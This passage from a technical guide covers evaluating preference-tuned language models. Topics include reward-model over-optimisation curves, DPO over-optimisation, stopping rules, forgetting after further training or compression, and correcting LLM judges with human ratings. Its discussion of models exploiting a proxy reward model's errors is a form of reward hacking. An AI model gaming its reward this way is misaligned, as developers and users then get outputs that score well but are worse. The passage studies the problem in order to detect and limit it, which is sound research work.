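*a* describes how fast the score rises at first, and *b* describes how quickly the gains run out. Both must be fitted to data separately for each method and reward model. The second formula fails very close to *K* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

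The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bx, so

x = a/(2b), K = a²/(4b²), highest gain = a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log x − b, so

log x = a/b − 1, K = e^(2a/b − 2), highest gain = b · e^(a/b − 1)

For best-of-n there is no need to estimate K by sampling, because it follows from n:

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-16 therefore has K = ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, and x is about 1.35. In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K = 6.25. Best-of-16 already gives a gain of 0.99, while reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when K = 20.1.

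The formulas also give the cost of stopping in the wrong place. The shares below are the same for any a and b.

| K relative to the peak | Share of highest gain, best-of-n | Share of highest gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal K costs less than going to double, so it is safer to stop slightly early.

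Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where K is about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where K is about 10. They also found that b shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger reward model could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

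In this study, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same K. This suggests that the larger model did not exploit the reward model's errors much faster, though the team tried only these two sizes.

### What the KL penalty did

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on K, the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller K, much like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given K, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

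The researchers warned that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, choosing β and choosing when to stop training are two ways of picking a point on the same curve, and developers who use a penalty still have to find the curve's peak.

K is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more K than best-of-n for the same gain, because it also changes the model in ways that don't affect the reward. In the earlier summarisation project, human raters found PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good at the same average reward, although the PPO models were further from the SFT model. An evaluator should compare methods by their best win rates and use K only to track a single method.

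The study's main weakness is that its "gold" score comes from a model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the study counts longer answers as a real improvement. The formulas describe how far one can optimise an imitation of a score before the original score falls, but they leave out the errors people make when labelling answers, which ordinary preference tuning can also exploit. All the reward models were built on GPT-3, so the proxies may have shared some of the gold model's errors and looked more reliable than they were. The summarisation curve is more direct evidence of what people think, though it comes from a single early reward model.

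### Direct methods over-optimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the references.

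For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as K grew. When β was low enough to let the model move far from its starting point, the best summaries often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and the largest IPO model showed little or none.

This can happen without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two votes, one for answer 1 over answer 2 and one for the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the model makes answers 1 and 2 relative to each other. If the reference model rates them equally, the loss is the same whether the tuned model splits its probability evenly between them or gives nearly all of it to answer 3, which nobody has judged. Real prompts have a vast number of unjudged answers. In a small artificial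 test, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in K. But a quadratic curve in the square root of K, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The win rates therefore support a rise and fall but don't determine its exact shape. They are weaker evidence about human preferences than the original summarisation curve because GPT-4 supplied all the ratings.

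Training statistics were little help in finding the best checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and how often the reward implied by the model's own probabilities ranked a pair correctly. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

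### How much optimisation the comparisons support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(K, log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. While K is smaller than log M, further tuning can still improve the model. Beyond that point, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a larger gain, and more tuning risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

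The argument treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of them will be relevant to any one prompt. The best of N such draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. However cleverly developers use the comparisons, the gain therefore cannot exceed

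σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). The fraction p is unknown in practice, so this is a rough guide. For the 64,832 comparisons in Reddit TL;DR, the second term in the formula is 11.8 if p is 1, and 7.2 if p is 0.01. The two main PPO models from that project had K of 14 and 18, yet raters clearly preferred their summaries to the references. Some of the K in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect quality, so a K above this limit does not prove over-optimisation.

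To test the dependence on M, the team labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these pairs. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt on 128 new prompts and found the n that gave the highest gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. With the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M, but with noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better. Returns clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the results can't separate the value of more votes from that of more varied prompts.

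If the formula is right, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. Nobody has tested this with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting the gain before tuning

The methods above need tuned checkpoints. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the start of the curve before any tuning. Their method, PACE, needs a set of answers that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. It gradually gives more weight to answers with high proxy scores and tracks the average human rating. K measures how far the weights have moved from being equal. For small K,

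gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

A measures how well the proxy agrees with people:

A = √2 × correlation between proxy and human ratings × standard deviation of human ratings

B describes how the gain bends as optimisation increases. If z is the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, and h is the human rating minus its average, then

B = average of hz² − ⅔ × (average of hz) × (average of z³)

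The first term is positive if answers with extreme proxy scores, high or low, have better human ratings than the rest. The second corrects for lopsided proxy scores. If a few answers score far above the others, shifting weight towards them uses up more K. When A is positive, a negative B means the gain is starting to level off.

If the correlation is 0.5, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and B is −0.3, then A is 0.71 and the predicted gain at K = 0.10 is 0.19 (0.22 − 0.03). The formula has the same form as the one for best-of-n, with B in place of −b. But Choi and colleagues derive it only for small K, so B cannot be used to predict the peak.

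They tested it on the SummEval news summaries by treating one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the target. They estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries, predicted the gain on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. At K = 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 points on the rating scale and the average prediction error was 0.017. Predicting from A alone gave an error of 0.031. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the gain was only 0.068 and the error was 0.012.

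These are good forecasts, but the test was fairly easy. Summaries of the same article could appear in both parts of the data, and the researchers only reweighted existing summaries instead of training a model.

A check with real DPO training went less well. The team tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 pairs chosen by one reward model, and used a second reward model in place of people. They then used the tuned model's probabilities to reweight a fixed set of 32 answers per prompt. The average gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same K. PACE's average error was 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. So far there is little reason to rely on PACE to forecast DPO's gains.

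The range is also very narrow. The researchers checked K only up to 0.10, and even best-of-2 has a K of ln 2 − ½, or 0.19. PACE therefore can't help an evaluator decide when to stop an ordinary PPO run. It could still help them reject a bad proxy early, since an A near zero means even gentle optimisation will bring little benefit. A second rating per answer is worth collecting, because it reduced the average error in B by about 30% when experts rated the summaries.

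### Why the training reward cannot be the test

Optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward overstates the improvement even when quality is still rising. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, best-of-16 picks an answer with a reward 2.50 above the mean. Half of that comes from the error, so quality has risen by only 1.25.

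With errors of this kind, quality would keep rising along with the reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the language model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping. Because the reward goes up in either case, it cannot show whether quality is rising or falling.

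A separate measure can track quality as optimisation continues, even if it is built in much the same way as the reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring outputs to match human judgment. Researchers in the two fields rarely draw on each other's work, and fewer than 10% of the citations in a sample of their papers were to the other field.

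This separation has a practical drawback. Gehrmann tested whether various models could detect if a summary was supported by its source, using almost 7,800 human judgments from the multilingual SEAHORSE dataset. A metric trained for this purpose had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose language model. The metric had an advantage because its training data came from the same dataset. Even so, teams that want a reward for faithfulness should try existing metrics before building a new reward model.

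Although the same model could serve as a reward or an evaluation metric, Gehrmann argues that one cannot replace the other, because a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. A team that uses a faithfulness metric as the reward needs a different faithfulness test for that run.

The test also needs different weaknesses from the first reward model. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will probably share many of the first one's errors, and so may a judge that labelled the training data. Human raters are the safest choice. If a judge does most of the evaluation, people should check its verdicts at both low and high K.

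### A stopping rule

The evaluator should write the rule down before training starts. A workable version is:

1. Save checkpoints at roughly equal steps in the square root of K, for example at K = 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. This puts more of them at the start, where quality changes fastest.
2. Measure each checkpoint's win rate on the same held-out prompts, against the same opponent.
3. Stop when two checkpoints in a row fail to beat the best earlier win rate.
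4. Choose the checkpoint with the smallest K whose win rate is within a fixed tolerance of the best, such as 2 points.
5. Have people compare that checkpoint with the SFT model on fresh prompts, and report this result as the gain.

In the invented run below, each win rate comes from 600 prompts.

| K | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate from raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
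| 1 | 52% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 58% |
| 9 | 72% | 60% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% |
| 25 | 84% | 52% |

Neither K = 16 nor K = 25 beats the 60% at K = 9, so training stops. The rule selects the checkpoint at K = 4 because it is within 2 points of the best. Selecting by reward alone would have given K = 25, which has lost 8 of the 20 points that raters saw at K = 9.

The rule requires two failures because a single one may be noise. If the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard error of 2.4 points, a checkpoint that is really 3 points better will still score lower about 11% of the time. Choosing a smaller K lowers the score only slightly, because the curve is flat near its peak, and it reduces the risk of errors that the raters have missed. A smaller K doesn't guarantee varied answers, so variety needs a separate test.

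Fitting a curve uses all the points at once. If the evaluator converts the raters' win rates in the table to log-odds and fits the two formulas to the gains, the peak is at K = 9.5 with the best-of-n formula and K = 8.1 with the reinforcement-learning formula. Both results are consistent with the table, where the best checkpoint is near K = 9. A fit to only the points before the peak is much less reliable, because those points contain little information about b.

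If quality peaks before the model is good enough, the developers can collect new comparisons of its latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, covering the same total distance x in k such rounds adds b · x · log k to the gain. In the earlier invented case with b = 0.4 and a peak at x = 4.48, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. That is probably optimistic, since it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the team tested neither assumption. If the new comparisons come from the held-out prompts, the evaluator will have no independent test left for the next round.

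## Testing what survives further training

A stopping rule can pick a good checkpoint, but developers rarely use that checkpoint unchanged. They may train it on legal questions or on a second set of preferences, then compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each step can undo some of the gain from preference tuning. Preference tuning may also have damaged abilities the model had before.

To find what preference tuning damaged, the evaluator compares the model before and after tuning on tests of other abilities. The evaluator also repeats the original preference test on the later model to find what later training damaged.

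### What preference tuning costs

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO alone caused large losses on public benchmarks, so the InstructGPT model that won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3 included a fix for these losses. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
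| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair was to keep training on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data during PPO. The model then maximised

average reward − βK + γ · average log-probability of the pretraining text

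with γ set to 27.8. This doubled the training time but hardly changed the raters' preferences. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. On the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value still left both reading scores below GPT-3's and sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty only covers answers to the training prompts, which seldom involve tasks like these.

The size of the alignment tax depends on the test prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The SFT model scored 15.8, so imitation training probably caused most of that loss. An evaluator who tested only GPT-3 and the repaired model would have blamed preference tuning.

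These results reveal little about summaries. Ouyang and colleagues list the same ROUGE-L score on Reddit as on CNN/DailyMail for each of the 12 models, which is almost certainly a copying error. More recent evidence shows that preference tuning can make summaries less faithful. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), RLHF lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary, by 1.2, 8.1 and 11.8 points in three of the tests.

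Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They used these definitions:

forgetting = average benchmark score before tuning − average benchmark score after tuning

preference accuracy = share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one

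Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tuned with DPO on 43,835 human comparisons of how helpful two replies were. The benchmark average covers general knowledge, science questions, programming, school mathematics and IFEval's checkable instructions.

| Training pairs | Benchmark average | IFEval | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 80.6 | 61.6 |
| All | 71.5 | 70.7 | 65.4 |
| Random 5% | 74.8 | 80.2 | 64.8 |
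| 5% chosen by the team's method | 76.0 | 78.5 | 66.3 |

Training on all the pairs lowered the average benchmark score by 5.4 points and the IFEval score by 9.9, so tuning for helpfulness made the model worse at following checkable instructions. An evaluator should therefore look at each benchmark as well as the average.

The team's method favours pairs whose answers have similar lengths and similar per-token probabilities under the original model, and avoids pairs that share much vocabulary with the benchmarks. It reduced forgetting to 0.9 points, but training on a random 5% of the pairs reduced it to 2.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from training less, with about 50 updates instead of 1,000. The three tuned models are too close in preference accuracy to rank, since each figure has a standard error of about 1 point.

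### Why ranking stored pairs is not enough

Preference accuracy is easy to measure because the model doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to judge them. For the same reason, it can't show that the model writes well. If a model gives the preferred answer a probability of two in a billion and the rejected answer one in a billion, it ranks the pair correctly, but nearly everything it writes will be other text, which could be good or bad.

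Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that well-known tuned models rank stored pairs poorly. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, ranked only 40% of AlpacaFarm's validation pairs correctly. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised this to 53%. Every extra token makes a text less probable, so the unadjusted measure lowers a model's score when people preferred the longer answer. Kim and colleagues used the unadjusted measure.

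DPO can also learn a lot from a pair without changing its ranking. Suppose the reference model finds the rejected answer e^c times more probable than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues proved that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair has fallen to

log(1 + e^(−βc))

The DPO loss on a misranked pair starts at log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1 and c at 20, it must fall to 0.13 before the model ranks the pair correctly. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

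The team also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which they measured by having GPT-4 judge answers to 500 prompts. Both rose early in training. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Ranking accuracy can serve as a quick check after a small update, but the evaluator needs newly written answers to check whether the model has kept its gain.

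### A before-and-after protocol

A test of later training needs at least three checkpoints: the model before preference tuning, the tuned model and the model after the later stage. The evaluator can then proceed as follows:

1. Before the later training starts, fix the test prompts, opponent, sampling settings, judge and largest acceptable loss. Remove any test prompts from the new training data.
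2. Have every checkpoint answer the same prompts, and store the answers. If there are several later stages, repeat this after each one.
3. Judge all the answers together in random order, so that a change in the raters or judge can't look like a change in the model.
4. Report each checkpoint's win rate against the fixed opponent and the retained share. Compare the latest model directly with the original tuned model as well.
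5. Run the checks for constraints, faithfulness and length on the same answers.
6. Report how much the model improved at the new task. A stage that barely changes the model will preserve the old gain without achieving anything.

If the budget allows, developers should also run the later training on a copy of the model that never had preference tuning. In the invented example from the first section, the win rate was 40% before preference tuning, 65% after it and 60% after training on legal documents, a retained share of 0.8. If the untuned copy reaches 52% after the same legal training, preference tuning accounts for only 8 points of the final score, about a third of its original 25-point gain. The tuned model still wins 60% of comparisons, but legal training alone would have produced 12 of the 20 points it gained over the initial 40%.

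One training run can be unusually good or bad, so the later stage is worth repeating with different random seeds. It is also worth repeating with several learning rates, since the learning rate can change the result far more than the seed does.

### A second round of preference tuning

Later training often consists of more preference tuning with a different aim. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) applied DPO twice to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first for one objective and then for another, and repeated each experiment with the objectives in the opposite order. They trained only small added matrices, about 1% of the model's parameters.

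Unlike Kim and colleagues, they measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, relative to the original model, so it starts at 50%. The table shows accuracy on the first objective through both stages. The last column gives the share of the gain above 50% that the model retained.

| Dataset | First objective → second | After first stage | After second stage | Retained share |
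|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless → helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 0.67 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful → harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 0.34 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 0.83 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless → helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 1.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful → harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 0.43 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following → honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 1.08 |
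| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 1.05 |

Models trained with sequential DPO retain between about a third and slightly more than all of their earlier gain, so no single rate of forgetting applies. The order of training matters a great deal. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the model kept all of its gain in harmlessness but less than half of its gain in helpfulness.

The two UltraFeedback results are a weak test of retention because the objectives overlap heavily. Training on instruction following alone had already raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, so the second stage was similar to further training on the first objective.

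An evaluator who reports only the average margin, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answers, can miss a loss on many pairs. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points, yet the average margin almost doubled from 0.62 to 1.23. This can happen if the margin grows greatly on a few pairs and shrinks on many others.

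Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin on about 61% of pairs, with the largest drops on the pairs that started with the largest margins. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, since unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again. On UltraFeedback, however, the pairs with the largest margins gained the most, which regression to the mean can't explain.

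The cause of the losses is unclear. The team found that updates for the second objective were almost at right angles to those for the first, so the two did not directly oppose each other. But in a space with 84 million dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles, so this is weak evidence about what caused the forgetting. The experiment scored only stored answers, so finding out whether the models' own answers got worse would require generating and judging them.

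### Learning rate, batch size and forgetting

Several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it trains the model on its own outputs (on-policy training). SFT uses text from other sources, which may change the model's existing behaviour more. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge this argument in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

They reran earlier experiments in which SFT had caused a lot of forgetting and GRPO, an on-policy form of reinforcement learning, had caused little. They changed only SFT's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and its batch size, the number of examples per update. In the table, "old abilities" is the average of five tests of other skills, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. All changes are in percentage points.

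| Model and new task | Training | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | SFT, original settings | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| | SFT, lower settings | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| | GRPO | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | +22.56 | −25.92 |
| | SFT, lower settings | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| | GRPO | +21.39 | −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge (MMLU) | SFT, original settings | +4.32 | −24.00 |
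| | SFT, lower settings | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| | GRPO | +8.65 | −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | SFT, original settings | +26.25 | −20.77 |
| | SFT, lower settings | +24.61 | −3.88 |
| | GRPO | +21.60 | −0.26 |

In the first case, cutting the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 128 to 16 turned a 33-point loss into a gain of 0.55 points. The model also learned the new task better. Most of the forgetting that earlier work had attributed to SFT came from the training settings.

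This removes much of the evidence that reinforcement learning inherently forgets less, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equal. GRPO still preserved more in both experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison also favours SFT somewhat, because the table shows an SFT run that Joshi and colleagues picked for good retention, while GRPO ran with settings based on the earlier work. A fair test would search both methods' settings equally thoroughly and select the runs to report by the same rule.

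The team did this for SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), another on-policy method. In SDFT, the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see a correct example. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions, and tested nine older abilities. They chose the settings that gave the highest total when they added the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities.

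| New task | SFT: average loss | SFT: IFEval loss | SDFT: average loss | SDFT: IFEval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.4 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 15.6 |
| Tool use | 2.8 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| Bar exam | 9.9 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 23.3 |

SDFT had a clear advantage over SFT on the bar exam, where it learned more and lost less on average. But it did not protect instruction following. It lost more than SFT on IFEval after chemistry and tool-use training, and about the same after bar exam training. For chemistry, both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. IFEval fell by 9 points in a case where the average loss was only 1.4, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss the drop.

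At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The model may still have the knowledge but fail to produce a usable answer. Instruction following and summarisation both require written answers, so a stable multiple-choice score is poor evidence that the model has kept either ability.

These results suggest that developers should choose settings for later training by both new-task gains and losses of old abilities. When the team chose SFT settings for chemistry by new-task accuracy alone, the model gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more points of its old abilities. They also tried choosing the settings with the largest new-task gain that kept the average loss of old abilities within a limit. For a preference-tuned model, it is safer to set a separate limit for each behaviour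 that matters, including IFEval performance and the preference win rate. Developers can't rely on training statistics to enforce these limits, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved indicated severe forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues started from models already post-trained by their developers and did not test earlier versions, so their results can't show what share of a preference-tuning gain survived. They leave DPO to future work.

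### Compression

Compression can also change behaviour. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares three kinds of compression. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, pruning removes some of the weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 28.3% on IFBench's checkable constraints before compression.

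| Compression | IFBench | Share of original IFBench score | Share of original knowledge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 28.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 25.3% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 25.0% | 88% | 85.5% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 20.7% | 73% | 83.7% |
| Pruned, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 12.7% | 45% | 95.1% |

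The distilled model kept nearly all of its knowledge scores but less than half of its IFBench score. The smaller differences are less certain because IFBench has only 300 prompts. For example, the gap between the two quantised models is only nine answers.

The share of the original score is also higher than the retained share, because it includes points the model could already earn before preference tuning. DPO raised the Tülu 3 8B model's IFBench score from 20.7% to 25.5%. If compression lowered the score back to 20.7%, the model would keep 81% of its pre-compression score but none of the gain from DPO.

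### The missing evidence on summaries

Few measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how later fine-tuning or compression affects summaries. Research on later fine-tuning often concerns safety. For example, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that even harmless training data can weaken aligned behaviour. The nearest evidence on summaries comes from studies of compression.

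*A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) compares full-precision and 4-bit models' summaries of fact-checking articles. Quantisation changed BERTScore by about 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of fairness, reports ROUGE and BERTScore for pruned models that summarised political tweets. Neither measure reliably detects small differences between good summaries, so these results can rule out a collapse in quality but not a loss of the preference gain.

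Evidence from a related task suggests that people might notice a difference after quantisation. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), quantisation modestly reduced the quality and faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers, and participants in a user study judged the explanations less coherent and trustworthy. Like summaries, explanations are free text, but readers have no source document to check them against.

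The most direct measurement of a lost preference gain still comes from the Tülu model, which kept 42% of its gain after constraint training. No study seems to have measured this for summaries by collecting human ratings before preference tuning, after it and after later training.

A team with a preference-tuned summariser could run this test at moderate cost. It would need summaries of the same 600 posts from each of the three checkpoints, and 1,800 human comparisons of those summaries with a fixed opponent's. If preference tuning had added 20 percentage points to the win rate, a retained share of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to detect a loss of half the gain, but not to distinguish a small loss from none.

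## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

A team that tests its summariser thoroughly will have a human win rate, a judge's win rate, a faithfulness score and several smaller measures for each checkpoint. These seldom all move in the same direction. One of the measures may be faulty, or all the measures may be correct and the model has improved at one thing and got worse at another. The evaluator has to find out which before deciding whether the model kept its gain.

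### Common disagreements and the next test

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate rises, people's stays flat | The judge favours length, formatting or a familiar style, or there are too few human votes to show a rise | Have people rate a random sample of the judged comparisons from both checkpoints, then compare answers of similar length |
| Constraint accuracy rises, preference falls | The model satisfies the checking code and neglects the request | Show raters the request without its constraints and ask which reply answers it better |
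| Preference rises, faithfulness falls | Summaries are longer or hide their errors better, or the check rejects true background | Compare errors per sentence, and have people check flagged sentences against the source without a time limit |
| ROUGE falls, preference rises | The model rewords more, or now writes better summaries than the references | Read 50 summaries to rule out broken outputs, and use a fixed model as the opponent |
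| Averages hold steady, variety or tone is lost | Each score covers one answer at a time | Sample 16 answers per prompt, count common openings, and compare each summary's sentiment with its source's |

Random error can produce any of these patterns, so it is worth ruling out before looking for another cause. Suppose a judge's comparisons of 5,000 pairs per checkpoint show a rise of 6 points, while human raters' comparisons of 300 pairs per checkpoint show a rise of 1 point. The standard errors of these rises are about 1 and 4 points, so the 5-point difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points and could be due to chance.

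If the difference is too large for chance, the judge's style bias is worth checking. In *Judging the Judges*, style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across models, while position bias was at most 0.04. Swapping the order of the answers will therefore leave most of the bias in place.

Correcting for length can backfire when people also prefer longer answers for good reasons. On SummEval, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a length correction there lowered a judge's score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The test covered only 20 articles, but the same thing happened on a set of general questions. An evaluator should check whether human votes also favour longer answers before correcting the judge for length.

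When constraint accuracy and preference disagree, both results may be right, and the verdict depends on how the output will be used. The constraint score matters more if another program reads the replies and fails whenever the format is wrong. If people read them, a reply that answers the question but breaks a word limit is usually better.

A loss of faithfulness is harder to offset with gains on other measures. Readers can see when a summary is clumsy or too long, but they can't tell that it is wrong without reading the source, which they wanted to avoid.

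### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An evaluator who distrusts the judge but can't afford thousands of human votes can combine the two. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give a weighted version, which for a win rate is

corrected win rate = human win rate + w × (judge's win rate on items only it rated − judge's win rate on items people also rated)

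The term in brackets estimates how unusual the human-rated items were. If the judge gives the model a lower win rate on those items than on the rest, they were probably a little harder than average for the model, so the human win rate needs to go up. The weight w sets the size of this correction, from none at 0 to the full amount at 1.

In an invented case, a judge gives a tuned summariser a win rate of 62% on 5,000 items. On 300 other items from the same pool, both people and the judge pick a winner. The judge gives the summariser 60% of those and people give it 54%. Their verdicts on the 300 items break down as follows:

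| | People prefer the summariser | People prefer the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the summariser | 126 | 54 |
| Judge prefers the opponent | 36 | 84 |

They agree on 210 of the 300 items, or 70%. The full correction gives 54 + (62 − 60), or 56%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate, which in words is

judge's win rate × (1 − judge's win rate) / N + (disagreement rate − bias²) / n

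where N is the number of items that only the judge rated, n is the number that people also rated, and the bias is the judge's win rate minus the human one. Here that is 0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + (0.30 − 0.06²) / 300, and its square root is a standard error of 3.2 points. The human ratings alone have a standard error of 2.9 points, so the full correction has made the estimate less precise.

The judge's win rate on the 300 items has its own standard error of about 2.8 points. Subtracting that win rate removes some of the noise from the choice of items people rated, but only if the judge and the raters respond to the items in the same way. With 70% agreement they often don't, so the subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

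A smaller weight fixes this. The best value is

w = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

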